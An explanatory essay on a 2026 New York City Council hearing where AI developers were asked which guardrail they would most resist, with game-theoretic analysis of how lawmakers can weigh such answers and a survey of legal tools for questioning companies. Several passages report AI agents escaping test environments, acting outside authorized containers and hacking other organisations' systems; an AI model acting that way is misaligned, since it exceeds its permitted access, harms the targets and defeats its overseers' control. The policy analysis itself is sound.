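# Asking AI developers which guardrails they would most resist: how lawmakers and regulators can get and weigh the answers

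## What did New York's Public Advocate ask AI developers in October 2026?

AI developers are the companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Cities, states and national governments are working out what to require of them. In this debate, a guardrail, or safeguard, is any such duty or limit on building, testing, releasing or selling an AI system, such as an outside audit of a model or a requirement that a human operator can shut it down. Lawmakers usually know less than the developers about how the systems work and what a given rule would cost, so they ask the developers, who have a stake in the answers.

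On 5 October 2026, at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI, Public Advocate Jumaane Williams asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, "What is the guardrail, that if we put it up ..." He then rephrased the question, asking them to name "the one guardrail that you don't want to see happen" and give the reason. The Public Advocate is an elected citywide watchdog who can introduce bills in the City Council but has no vote there.

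The two wordings differ slightly. The first is about which rule the company would fight, and the second is about which rule it dislikes. A company can dislike a rule intensely without fighting it, for instance because the fight would look bad. Williams also asked for a reason, which gives a lawmaker something to examine even if the company picks its guardrail diplomatically.

In a press release that day, the office of the NYC Public Advocate (2026) said the question implies that lawmakers should pursue the level of guardrail that companies resist most. That inference is contestable, because a company may fight a rule that would really constrain it or one that would cost a great deal and protect nobody. In his prepared statement, Williams compared AI with smartphones and social media, where governments were left correcting harms that companies had often known about. He wanted the city to limit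 people's exposure to AI until developers had shown their products to be safe. His office's September report, *Artificially Inevitable*, makes more modest recommendations, including closer oversight of the city's contracts with vendors, data privacy protections, and training for workers in jobs exposed to AI.

The release contains no reply from any of the four companies, and press coverage of the hearing focuses on other exchanges. Any answers the witnesses gave are in the recording and in the transcript that the civic technology group BetaNYC has published. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists the hearing as ten hours and eight minutes long, with 830 speaker turns by 106 speakers. Until someone takes the replies from that record, there is no basis for attributing a particular answer to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Their known positions on other bills are a poor substitute,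 because a company may tell a council one thing under oath, with three rivals at the same table, and write something else in a letter about a bill in another state.

### Who was in the room

The session was a Committee of the Whole, so every council member could attend and ask questions. Council Speaker Julie Menin chaired it with Carmen De La Rosa, the chair of the technology committee. The city billed it as the first such hearing in the nation and the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). That can only be true of city councils, since the US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. A string of incidents prompted the hearing, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). In these incidents, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions on their own, had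 broken into computer systems without authorization, including those of several federal agencies.

The council had first aimed higher than the witnesses it got. It had called Altman and other company heads to testify, as Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reported ten days before the hearing. By the end of September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath, according to Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, but they sent staff below the top. Chen lists them:

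- Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations, for OpenAI
- Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, for Anthropic
- Alice Friend, who directs AI policy globally, for Google
- Shane Cahill, director of AI policy and legislation, for Meta

Three of the four work on policy, so they were probably in a good position to know which rules their employers would fight, and used to not volunteering that information. The fourth, Graham, tests models.

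Former employees also testified. Chen lists Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Turner testified under subpoena. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report, the former employees described a reckless culture at companies racing to build technology they do not know how to control. The company witnesses told the council that their systems already improve people's daily lives and that safety is their first concern. They also said they were open to some of the council's proposals, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills*, found that they made few firm yes-or-no promises.

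A fifth company, Elon Musk's SpaceX AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not attend the hearing. Menin had subpoenaed Musk and the company on 28 September. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that this was her first use of the council's subpoena power. The subpoena allowed the company to send someone other than Musk. Menin told the hearing that the council would go to court.

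### What the council was considering

Williams asked his question in general terms, but the four witnesses had specific guardrails to consider, because the hearing covered ten measures. Members had already introduced two of them. The other eight were "preconsidered", meaning that the council was hearing them before they were formally introduced.

Menin's lead draft drew the most questioning. Under it, nobody could market, sell or deploy an AI model in the city unless a third-party validator had validated it (the draft's term for an outside audit) and a human operator had the technical means to stop it, temporarily or permanently. In Rijo's account of the draft, safety is one of many things the validator would assess. Others include the model's accuracy, whether its confidence matches how often it is right, how it handles inputs unlike its training data, whether the same input produces the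 same output, and how fast it runs. The validator would also assess where data comes from, how it is handled, and whether the model's results burden some groups more than others. Much of this suits a system that does a single job, such as screening loan applications, better than a general-purpose model that can write software or operate a computer. A developer could therefore object to the draft as unworkable and still accept outside audits in principle.

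The penalty is up to $25,000 per instance, with the same maximum for a falsified validation. One fine of that size would be negligible for Google or Meta, but the total could grow very large if the city counted each sale or each deployment as an instance. The city's office of cyber command would write the detailed rules, including who qualifies as a validator, and the law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

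Witnesses also commented on the definition of a validator. A validator cannot be an affiliate of the developer, but it is "retained, contracted, or otherwise engaged by" the developer and must disclose any financial interest. The developer would therefore hire its own examiner, much as companies hire their own financial auditors. This complicates any answer to Williams, because two companies could give opposite answers without disagreeing. One could tell the council that it welcomes outside validation, meaning by an examiner it chooses, while another could name outside validation as the rule it would resist most, meaning by an examiner the city picks.

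A companion draft on enforcement, also Menin's, would let anyone file a complaint with the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which would have to investigate unless the complaint was frivolous, false or a duplicate. The complainant would receive 25 percent of what the city recovered, or 50 percent if the city designated that person to bring the case. This could matter more to a developer than the size of the fine, because an engineer who knew of a violation would have a financial reason to report it, and the city would no longer depend on its own inspectors to find violations.

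The incident-reporting draft, from Majority Whip Kamillah Hanks, would give city agencies and city contractors 24 hours to tell cyber command about an AI safety incident. A developer that sells nothing to the city would not have to report. Another bill, in Chen's summary, would make companies liable for weak safeguards by letting New Yorkers sue when those safeguards lead to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its limits. Two of the remaining measures have little to do with building models. De La Rosa's Int. 161 would have the city report each year on how algorithmic tools affect its own employees, and Int. 504, from Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams, covers deceptive AI-made media of elected officials and candidates, with fines of up to $2,500 per depiction.

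### Menin's question and OpenAI's reply

A different exchange made the news. Menin asked each company witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer, for OpenAI, answered "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Clark (2026) took his headline, *'I don't know'*, from Dwyer's answer.

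Menin's verdict seems harsh to me as a description of the whole reply, but there is a real gap in it.

If a 1% chance of catastrophe is already too high, the difference between 1% and 20% does not change what a developer ought to do, and Dwyer could fairly say so. She also offered a standard, which was that OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. In the Associated Press account, she did not say who would judge that case or whether OpenAI's present models meet the standard. Her standard also applies earlier than Menin's lead draft, because it covers training, while the draft governs marketing, sale and deployment.

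Coxon gave an estimate in words rather than a number, telling the council he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity loses control of AI on the current path, possibly to the point of extinction. Menin's question requires a forecast about the world, so no one could check his answer, and an honest expert may have no good number to give. But a company can know which rule it would spend money and effort to stop, so "I don't know" is a much weaker reply to Williams's question.

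### What happened afterwards

When Rijo wrote on 6 October, the council was still waiting for written answers from the companies. SpaceX AI agreed to testify after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, to a second hearing on 16 October.

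The threat of a court order got the company to attend that hearing, but the company still chose its witness, and the hearing produced few answers. Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, told the council that three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she knew nothing of his dismissal or his allegations. Menin showed that Grok could produce a sexualized image of her within seconds, and Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into the incident. The Riverdale Press took the title of its article, *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026), from De La Rosa's verdict.

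BKReader reported on 20 October that the council was still considering its bills and that the technology committee planned further correspondence and legislation. The article doesn't mention a vote on any of the ten measures, written answers from the first four companies, or anyone putting Williams's question to SpaceX AI.

### Stated positions, revealed positions and voluntary commitments

If all four answers to Williams were available, each would be a stated position, meaning what a developer says about a rule in testimony, in a letter, in a reply to a government consultation or in public. Dwyer's standard for training is a stated position. So is the agreement of Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the days after Coxon resigned, that AI development needs to slow down. The oath on 5 October gives such statements some extra weight, but mostly where they concern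 facts. A witness who lies about a past incident runs a legal risk, but one who names the second-most-unwelcome guardrail instead of the first runs very little, because hardly anyone could prove it.

A revealed position is what a developer's lobbying, spending, signatures and conduct show that it wants or will accept. SpaceX AI's absence on 5 October is a small example. The company preferred not to face the council's questions that day, but a lawmaker can't tell from its absence whether it would rather accept an outside audit or liability. Kim's figure of three employees in 200, if correct, is better evidence of how much the company wanted to spend on safety training.

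A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the developer has no legal duty to keep, such as the steps in the accord that leading developers reached with the White House in late September. It is a statement at first, and becomes evidence of a revealed position once the developer has kept or dropped it.

Williams's first wording spans these categories, and it is useful because a company that answers it has to say in advance what it will do. Lobbying leaves traces that a later council could compare with the answer. If a developer said it would fight a shutdown requirement hardest, then spent the next year opposing a liability bill and leaving shutdown rules alone, the council could see the mismatch.

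## What can a developer's objection tell a lawmaker?

When a developer objects to a guardrail, the guardrail would probably burden the developer. The objection is much weaker evidence that the guardrail would benefit the public. The NYC Public Advocate's office conflated the two in its press release, treating the guardrail that companies resist most as the one to pursue. Whether that inference is sound depends on how closely the burden on developers is related to the benefit to the public.

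### A worked example

Suppose a council can pass one of four guardrails. The benefits and costs below are invented and all in the same unit, and the council does not know them. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. Pre-release approval means a developer needs an authority's permission before releasing a model.

| Guardrail | Benefit to the public | Cost to the developer | Net benefit |
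| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Outside audit | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Liability | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Pre-release approval | 6 | 9 | −3 |

If developers resist each guardrail in proportion to its cost, an honest developer will name pre-release approval as the one it would most resist. A council that follows the inference will then pass the only measure on the list that produces a net loss.

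Now suppose that approval is worth 15 to the public, perhaps because it would stop a disastrous release. Its net benefit becomes 6, the highest of the four. The developer's cost is still 9, so the developer honestly answers "pre-release approval" whether approval is the worst choice or the best. The council has to learn the benefit from some other source.

Liability needs separate treatment because part of what a developer pays goes to victims. Suppose 4 of the 7 units are compensation and the other 3 are lawyers and extra precautions. If the public benefit of 9 already includes the compensation, the payments cancel out and the net benefit of 2 is right. But if the 9 includes only the harm that liability prevents, the table counts the compensation as a cost to the developer but not as a gain to the victims. The net benefit should then be 6, which is higher than the outside audit's. A developer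 could therefore strongly oppose liability because of payments that are not a loss to society as a whole.

The table also leaves out burdens on other people, such as customers who wait longer for a product. A developer has little reason to complain about those.

### When resistance does point to the right guardrail

The inference works only if companies resist costlier guardrails more strongly. This is only roughly true, because a company puts its effort where it might change the outcome, and a ruinous bill with no sponsor is not worth fighting. Williams's wording, "if we put it up", deals with some of this because the company has to suppose that the guardrail has already been proposed.

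Benefit also has to rise faster than cost. Moving from incident reporting to an outside audit meets this condition, adding 2 to the cost and 4 to the benefit, but moving from the audit to liability fails it, adding 4 to the cost and only 1 to the benefit. When approval is worth 15, the council still ends up with the best measure, but partly by luck, since liability is the second most resisted guardrail and the least valuable after subtracting its cost.

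Tobacco control comes closer to meeting these conditions. ASH, a British anti-smoking charity, describes a "scream test" in *Big Tobacco is desperate to prevent ‘plain packaging’ spreading around the world*. If the industry campaigns so hard against plain cigarette packs, ASH reasons, the packs must work. This reasoning has some force because the companies' losses closely track the public benefit. The rule is meant to get people to smoke less, and cigarette makers lose money when they do.

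Some of the tobacco companies' opposition, however, was about their profit margins on premium brands. Plain packs make a premium brand look like a budget one, so it is hard to charge extra for it. The companies stood to lose that margin even if nobody quit, and expensive cigarettes are as deadly as cheap ones. Anyone who judged the health benefit by how strongly the companies protested would have overestimated it. Governments didn't have to rely on the protest, since researchers had separate evidence that plain packs make smoking less appealing.

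Some AI guardrails resemble the tobacco case. If a chatbot keeps teenagers talking late into the night, limiting those hours reduces both the harm and the developer's revenue. An outside audit, by contrast, burdens the developer with fees, staff time, delay and a risk to its trade secrets, while its benefit depends on the defects the examiner finds, and an expensive audit may find none.

A badly drafted bill can also provoke an objection that has little to do with safety. In written testimony on New York City's ten measures, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" could cover routine software and customer service tools (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). If the Chamber is right, the bills would impose substantial costs on many firms for almost no gain in safety. In that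 case, the council should fix the definitions, and the strength of the protest doesn't show how valuable the guardrail itself is.

### What happens once developers know how the council will use the answer

So far the developer has been honest. But suppose it knows that the council will pass whichever guardrail it names. It would lose 9 by naming approval, 7 by naming liability, and 1 by naming incident reporting, so its best choice among the four is to object to incident reporting as strongly as it can.

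An even safer answer for a developer is to name a guardrail that nobody is proposing, such as a permanent ban on training new models. This answer does the developer no harm, and it is probably true, since most developers would hate such a ban. A lawmaker would find it hard to call the answer evasive.

A council that falls for the complaint about incident reporting gains 3, which is better than the −3 it would have got from acting on an honest answer, but it misses the audit, worth 5. A lawmaker who expects the trick will stop giving weight to any answer.

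### How much a costless answer can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of it a listener can believe when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome.

In their model, applied to a guardrail, the true cost to the developer, *t*, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows *t*. The regulator decides how far to soften the guardrail, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the softening to equal *t*. The developer wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias, which the regulator knows. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the softening it wants and the softening the regulator chooses.

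Developers would not keep reporting their exact costs. With *b* = 0.1, a developer whose cost is 0.5 would report 0.6 to a regulator who believed every number. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer answer can survive. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with the split at some cost *x*. A regulator who hears "low" knows that the cost lies between 0 and *x*, and does best to choose the middle, *x*/2. On hearing "high" it chooses (1 + *x*)/2. For the split to hold, a developer whose cost is exactly *x* must not care which word it uses. If it preferred "high", developers with costs just below *x* would prefer "high" too, and "low" would no longer mean what the regulator took it to mean. This developer wants a softening of *x* + *b*, so that point has to lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

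*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + ¼

Solving for *x* gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*. With a bias of 0.1, the split is at 0.3, and the regulator chooses 0.15 or 0.65.

The developer has reason to answer honestly because exaggerating would get it more softening than it wants. If its true cost is 0.2, it would like a softening of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it 0.15, which is a little too small, and saying "high" gets it 0.65, which is far too large. The model assumes the developer dislikes going that far past its target, so it says "low".

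At *b* = 0.25 the formula puts the split at 0, so every developer says "high" and the regulator learns nothing. If the bias is small enough, more than two messages can be credible. Dean (2017) derives the general pattern from the same indifference condition in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, though there the listener has the bias. In the version here, each band of costs is 4*b* wider than the band below it. Three bands therefore need 12*b* to be less than 1, which rules out a third message at *b* = 0.1.

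| Bias (*b*) | Most messages that can be credible | Where the splits fall | Share of the regulator's squared error that the answer removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

When the bias is modest, a regulator can therefore learn a good deal from a single believable word. It learns more when a developer admits a guardrail would be cheap than when one complains it would be expensive. At *b* = 0.1, "low" places the cost in a band 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a band 0.7 wide.

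Words in this model get their meaning purely by convention, and Dean remarks that the names of football teams would work as well. A regulator who hears that a guardrail is "unworkable" may have learned only that the cost is somewhere above 0.3. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them, so a small bias doesn't guarantee communication.

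Developers lose from this too. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that a speaker who has not yet learned its private information would choose the equilibrium with the most messages, as the listener would. A developer that regulators have learned to ignore will have trouble getting them to heed a true warning.

The model also assumes that the developer knows its cost, which is doubtful for several of the New York bills. Tomkowitz complains that businesses cannot work out compliance costs until rulemaking sets the standards, and Menin's validation draft does leave its detailed rules to the city's cyber command. A company might then answer "high" only because it fears what the rules will be. The regulator also doesn't know *b*, which probably differs from one company to the next, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for any real hearing.

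### Why a ranking can be more believable than a complaint

Williams asked each company for its single most unwelcome guardrail, which requires the company to compare guardrails. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) find that a speaker's ranking of issues can be credible even if the speaker would exaggerate about each issue when asked about it separately. They call this comparative cheap talk.

Suppose liability would cost a developer 7 and approval would cost it 9. The council will pass both but has time to soften one, which would halve its cost. Softening approval would save the developer 4.5, and softening liability would save it 3.5. The developer wants both softened, but since it has to choose, it is in its interest to name the costlier one, approval. Even if it exaggerates both costs, its choice still shows which is greater.

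For this result, Chakraborty and Harbaugh require both sides to agree on the order of the actions they want, even if they disagree strongly about their size. A council meets this condition if it softens the most costly guardrail, but not if it passes a guardrail because companies resist it most, since an honest ranking would then give the developer the outcome it least wants. Companies could therefore answer the Public Advocate's question truthfully if they did not expect lawmakers to use the answer as the press release implies.

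A ranking can also be unreliable if a developer cares far more about one issue than about any other. If that issue is liability, perhaps because the developer fears a precedent in court, it may name liability whatever the true costs are. Sorting guardrails into broad groups sometimes works where a full ranking would fail, much as a stock analyst sorts shares into "buy" and "sell".

### Costly signals and the chance of a check

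Lawmakers can also look for things a developer would say or do only if it meant them, because faking them would do it too much harm. Economists call these costly signals. They work only if sending them harms a dishonest developer more than an honest one.

Suppose an honest, careful developer would lose 1 unit by opening its models to an examiner it did not choose, while a developer with hidden defects would lose 6. If volunteering earns either of them public trust worth 3 units, only the careful one volunteers, and its offer is evidence to the council that it is careful. If both would lose only 1 unit, both would volunteer, and the offer would not help the council tell them apart.

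A lobbying campaign is a narrower kind of costly signal. Suppose it costs 2 and lowers a guardrail's chance of passing from certainty to one half. The campaign is worth the money only if the guardrail would cost the company more than 4. A council that sees the campaign can therefore infer that the company expects a cost above 4. In the worked example, only liability and approval would cost that much. The spending indicates a minimum private cost but, like a spoken objection, does not measure the public benefit.

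The chance of being checked can also discourage false claims. The economist Eric Rasmusen, writing on lobbying in 1993, looked at politicians who can investigate a claim before they decide, so that a false claim may be wasted effort. Suppose a false claim costs a company $1 million to prepare and saves it $4 million if nobody checks. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of a check is below 75%. If the company would also lose $7 million when caught, that threshold falls to about 27%. But checking uses the politician's resources, so once most claims seem honest, the politician is tempted to stop, and lying becomes profitable again.

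### Advice that goes against the adviser's interest

Calvert (1985) argues in *The value of biased information* that an adviser's recommendation can be most informative when it runs against the adviser's known bias. This gives lawmakers a reason to doubt that neutral experts are always better advisers than developers.

Another invented example shows why. A council thinks there is a 50% chance that a guardrail would do more good than harm, and will pass it only if that chance rises to at least 75%. It asks a neutral expert who is right 70% of the time. The expert's support would raise the chance to only 70%, so the council votes no whatever the expert advises.

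The developer opposes 95% of bad guardrails and 80% of good ones. When it objects, the council's confidence in the guardrail drops only from 50% to about 46%. When it supports the guardrail, confidence rises to 80% and the council passes it. The developer judges guardrails less accurately than the expert, or at least reports its judgment less accurately, yet only the developer can change this council's vote. It will rarely do so, because with these numbers it supports only one guardrail in eight.

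Calvert also shows that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out sources that lean toward its existing view, a practice called "selective exposure". Agreement from such a source changes little, but disagreement is a serious warning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes and an unexpected recommendation can alert them to a bad plan in time.

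All this requires the lawmaker to know which way the adviser leans, which is less obvious with AI developers than it looks. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said their advanced products need regulation, so a general statement of support from either is unsurprising and gives the lawmaker little information. Support may also serve a company's interest. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports that some critics believe the push for AI safety aims to sideline American companies that favour more open-source models. If they are right about a given bill, a developer that endorses it is following its bias. It would be surprising for a developer to back a specific duty that costs it more than it costs its rivals.

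The same discount applies to witnesses on the other side. Coxon was already a leading voice for regulation before he spoke to the council, so his call for safeguards was predictable. If he had told members that one of their ten measures was useless, they would have had a strong reason to look at it again.

### Rival witnesses and claims that lawmakers can check

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two families. One is cheap talk, in which a speaker can say anything. In the other, which economists call verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. Speakers reveal much more under verifiable disclosure.

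Suppose a developer has an internal document estimating that an audit would cost it 1, 2, 3 or 4. It can show the regulator the document or withhold it, and it wants the regulator to believe the cost is high. A developer with an estimate of 4 shows the document. A regulator who sees no document can then rule out 4, so a developer with an estimate of 3 does better to show its document than to let the regulator assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to an estimate of 2. Only a developer with an estimate of 1 withholds the document, so a regulator who sees no document can infer that the estimate is 1.

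This takes a regulator who is sceptical, knows which way the developer wants to push, and knows that the document exists. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that a decision maker this well informed and sophisticated may not need competing witnesses. For a naive or badly informed one, competition is not generally enough. But if the witnesses' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker can manage with less prior knowledge and sophistication, because one side will want to reveal whatever the other wants to hide.

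The four companies at the New York hearing may share an interest in what the council believes, even though they compete fiercely for customers. If all four want to avoid outside audits, none has a reason to produce a document showing that audits are cheap. Because there are so few of them, they could also easily agree in advance on what to leave out, although nothing in the coverage of the hearing suggests that they did.

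Silence is also harder to interpret here than in the theory. A company may have no cost estimate because it never made one, which is reasonable when the rules haven't been written. A sceptical lawmaker who assumes the cost is low whenever an estimate is missing would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Adding more witnesses may not solve the problem, and in some models it makes each one less truthful. In the cheap-talk example, a developer with a low cost stays honest because falsely claiming a high cost would move the regulator further than the developer wants. When several companies speak, each one's answer moves the regulator less, so each company runs less risk of overshooting and has more reason to exaggerate.

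*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal adviser who knows less, a biased adviser who knows more, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser. A council weighing its own staff against a developer's engineers faces something like this choice, though it would have trouble measuring how much bias would justify each change.

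Some witnesses do have opposed interests. A developer of open models may want lawmakers to see how a proposed rule favours rivals with closed models. Firms that hope to sell audits have a reason to show that audits are practical, but also to overstate what audits can find. Former employees know the laboratories from inside. Chen reports that Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Confidentiality protects the employee, but if the council cannot put the evidence to the company, the company has no chance to correct it.

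Some claims by former employees are easier to check than others. Coxon told the council that the companies' approach was to "Move fast, break things, fix them later." A company can deny that, but the denial wouldn't settle anything. Devin Kim's count of SpaceX AI's safety staff can be checked, because the company must have staffing records for the period, and they would show if the count is too low. If the council asks for those records and the company produces nothing, members have good reason to believe Kim.

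## What powers do lawmakers and regulators have to get an answer?

Governments can request answers from AI developers or demand them, and a company takes a risk by staying silent only when the answer is demanded. The table lists the main ways governments question AI developers, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest by what a company risks if it stays silent or lies.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who must answer | Published? | Penalty for silence or falsehood |
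| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislator's letter | None needed | Nobody | If either side releases it | None for silence, and rarely any for a false reply |
| Voluntary testimony | Rules of the legislature | Nobody | Usually | None for silence; lying to a congressional investigation is a crime |
| Question for the record | Committee practice | Nobody, though most witnesses do | Usually, with the transcript | As for testimony |
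| Request for information | An agency's general powers or an executive order | Nobody | Usually | None for silence; knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime |
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | Administrative Procedure Act | Nobody | Yes | Silence can forfeit an argument in court; lying as above |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | AI Act, Article 56 | Nobody | Drafts yes, most comments no | None specific to the drafting |
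| Congressional subpoena | Congress's implied constitutional power | Whoever it names | If the committee chooses | Up to a year in prison for defiance, up to five for perjury |
| Federal Trade Commission 6(b) order | FTC Act, section 6(b) | Whoever it names | Usually as a summary report | Daily fines; up to three years in prison for a willful falsehood |
| European Commission request | AI Act, Article 91 | Developers of general-purpose models | Not as a rule | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
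| California's SB 53 | State statute | Nobody has to answer a question, but false statements on certain subjects are illegal | Covers public statements | Up to $1 million per violation |

Like the oath on 5 October, all of these instruments work better for getting facts than preferences. A company already has staffing figures when it is asked for them, but it may have no position on a guardrail until its managers decide on one, and they can delay that decision. A witness could then truthfully testify that the company has taken no position.

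### Letters, invitations and written follow-ups

Any legislator can write to a company, and the company can ignore the letter. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from cybersecurity tests and hacked other companies' systems. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests, and 22 lawmakers asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had added since (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Minority members of Congress cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), so letters were the main tool they had.

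OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. Representative Greg Casar, who led the effort, called the replies "insufficient", and his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) links to them. Neither company had released the logs he wanted. Anthropic had also not told him how many times in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorized container, or whether the company had disclosed those events to anyone.

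These are questions of fact, and the companies could presumably have answered more of them. They may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, which could expose the victims' systems or help other attackers, but a company that receives only a letter can make that decision itself. A false reply would also have carried little legal risk. The main federal false-statement law, section 1001 of the criminal code, covers investigations that a congressional committee has authorized, but probably not letters that members send on their own behalf.

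Questions a company skips are still useful to whoever next holds subpoena power. The law firm BakerHostetler's guide for companies, *Preparing for Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, describes letters sent this term as a likely basis for subpoenas in the next. Anthropic's missing count is an obvious candidate for such a subpoena.

Companies can decline an invitation to testify as easily as they can ignore a letter. Those that accept give up some control, because legislators can ask follow-up questions in public. In January 2026, a New York State Senate committee heard four industry bodies on a bill that would require audits of AI used in high-risk decisions such as hiring. The Senate's *Hearing Report* (2026) records many objections to audits. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, argued that there are too few qualified AI auditors and that firms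 would feel pressure to hire lenient ones. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance preferred companies' internal assessments and warned that outside auditors could endanger trade secrets.

The same witnesses were less forthcoming about what they would accept. Senator John Liu asked Alex Alonso, of a human resources association, what the industry had against transparency, and Alonso described a platform that connects workers without degrees to employers. Liu then asked how the panel would prevent demographic bias when AI narrows a pool of applicants. The report notes that neither question got a direct answer. Because the witnesses spoke for associations, a member developer can later take a different position.

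After a hearing, a committee can send a witness written questions, called questions for the record, and it normally publishes the answers with the transcript. This helps when witnesses don't have the information to hand, but it helps less when they would rather not commit themselves. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked each witness whether they would support a bailout of AI companies. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a Mr. Flynn answered that he hadn't seen "any particular proposal" but was "happy to take it back", a common way of offering to reply later. In a written reply, he could have truthfully repeated that he hadn't seen a particular proposal.

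Written questions are better suited to getting facts. After Mark Zuckerberg testified in 2018, Facebook, now Meta, sent a House committee 747 pages of answers, in which it disclosed that it had shared users' data with 52 hardware and software companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman also answered written questions after his 2023 Senate testimony. The Senate committee published his answers, so later lawmakers can compare them with what OpenAI does.

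### Consultations on plans, rules and codes

A request for information is an open invitation to comment, and nobody has to reply. In February 2025 the White House science office used one to ask for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 comments and published them.

OpenAI asked for federal preemption, which would bar states from making their own AI rules, and for voluntary cooperation between developers and the federal government in place of those rules. It also wanted to remain free to train on copyrighted material. Google also supported preemption and copyright exceptions, and argued that developers should not be held responsible for what customers do with their models. Meta defended openly released models. Anthropic instead asked for more government testing of models for national security risks, tighter export controls on chips, and 50 gigawatts of additional power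 for AI by 2027.

The White House had asked for the "highest priority policy actions", so the companies sent wish lists. A lawmaker can learn from them that OpenAI and Google disliked having many different state rules, but not which state rule either would fight hardest. Omissions are even harder to interpret, because a company that didn't mention outside audits may have been content with them or hoped nobody would bring them up. The criminal law on false statements covers comments to federal agencies, but it is of little use here because a wish list contains few factual claims that could be false.

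In September 2025, the science office came closer to Williams's question by asking which particular federal rules hinder AI, though it asked only about rules already in force.

Comments tend to be more specific when there is a draft to criticize. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, invited comments in July on a proposed policy statement. The requirements are stricter for binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain its final decision, and courts can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection.

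Developers therefore have a strong reason to submit their objections in writing, with evidence. Courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so a company that stays silent may be unable to raise it in court later. But this also gives its lawyers a strong reason to submit weak objections along with the strong ones. The agency then receives a nearly complete list of objections in no useful order, whereas the answer to Williams's question would be a single item from that list.

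In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest AI models to report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. It collected comments but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Companies had put objections on the record, but the department was not yet required to say which ones it accepted.

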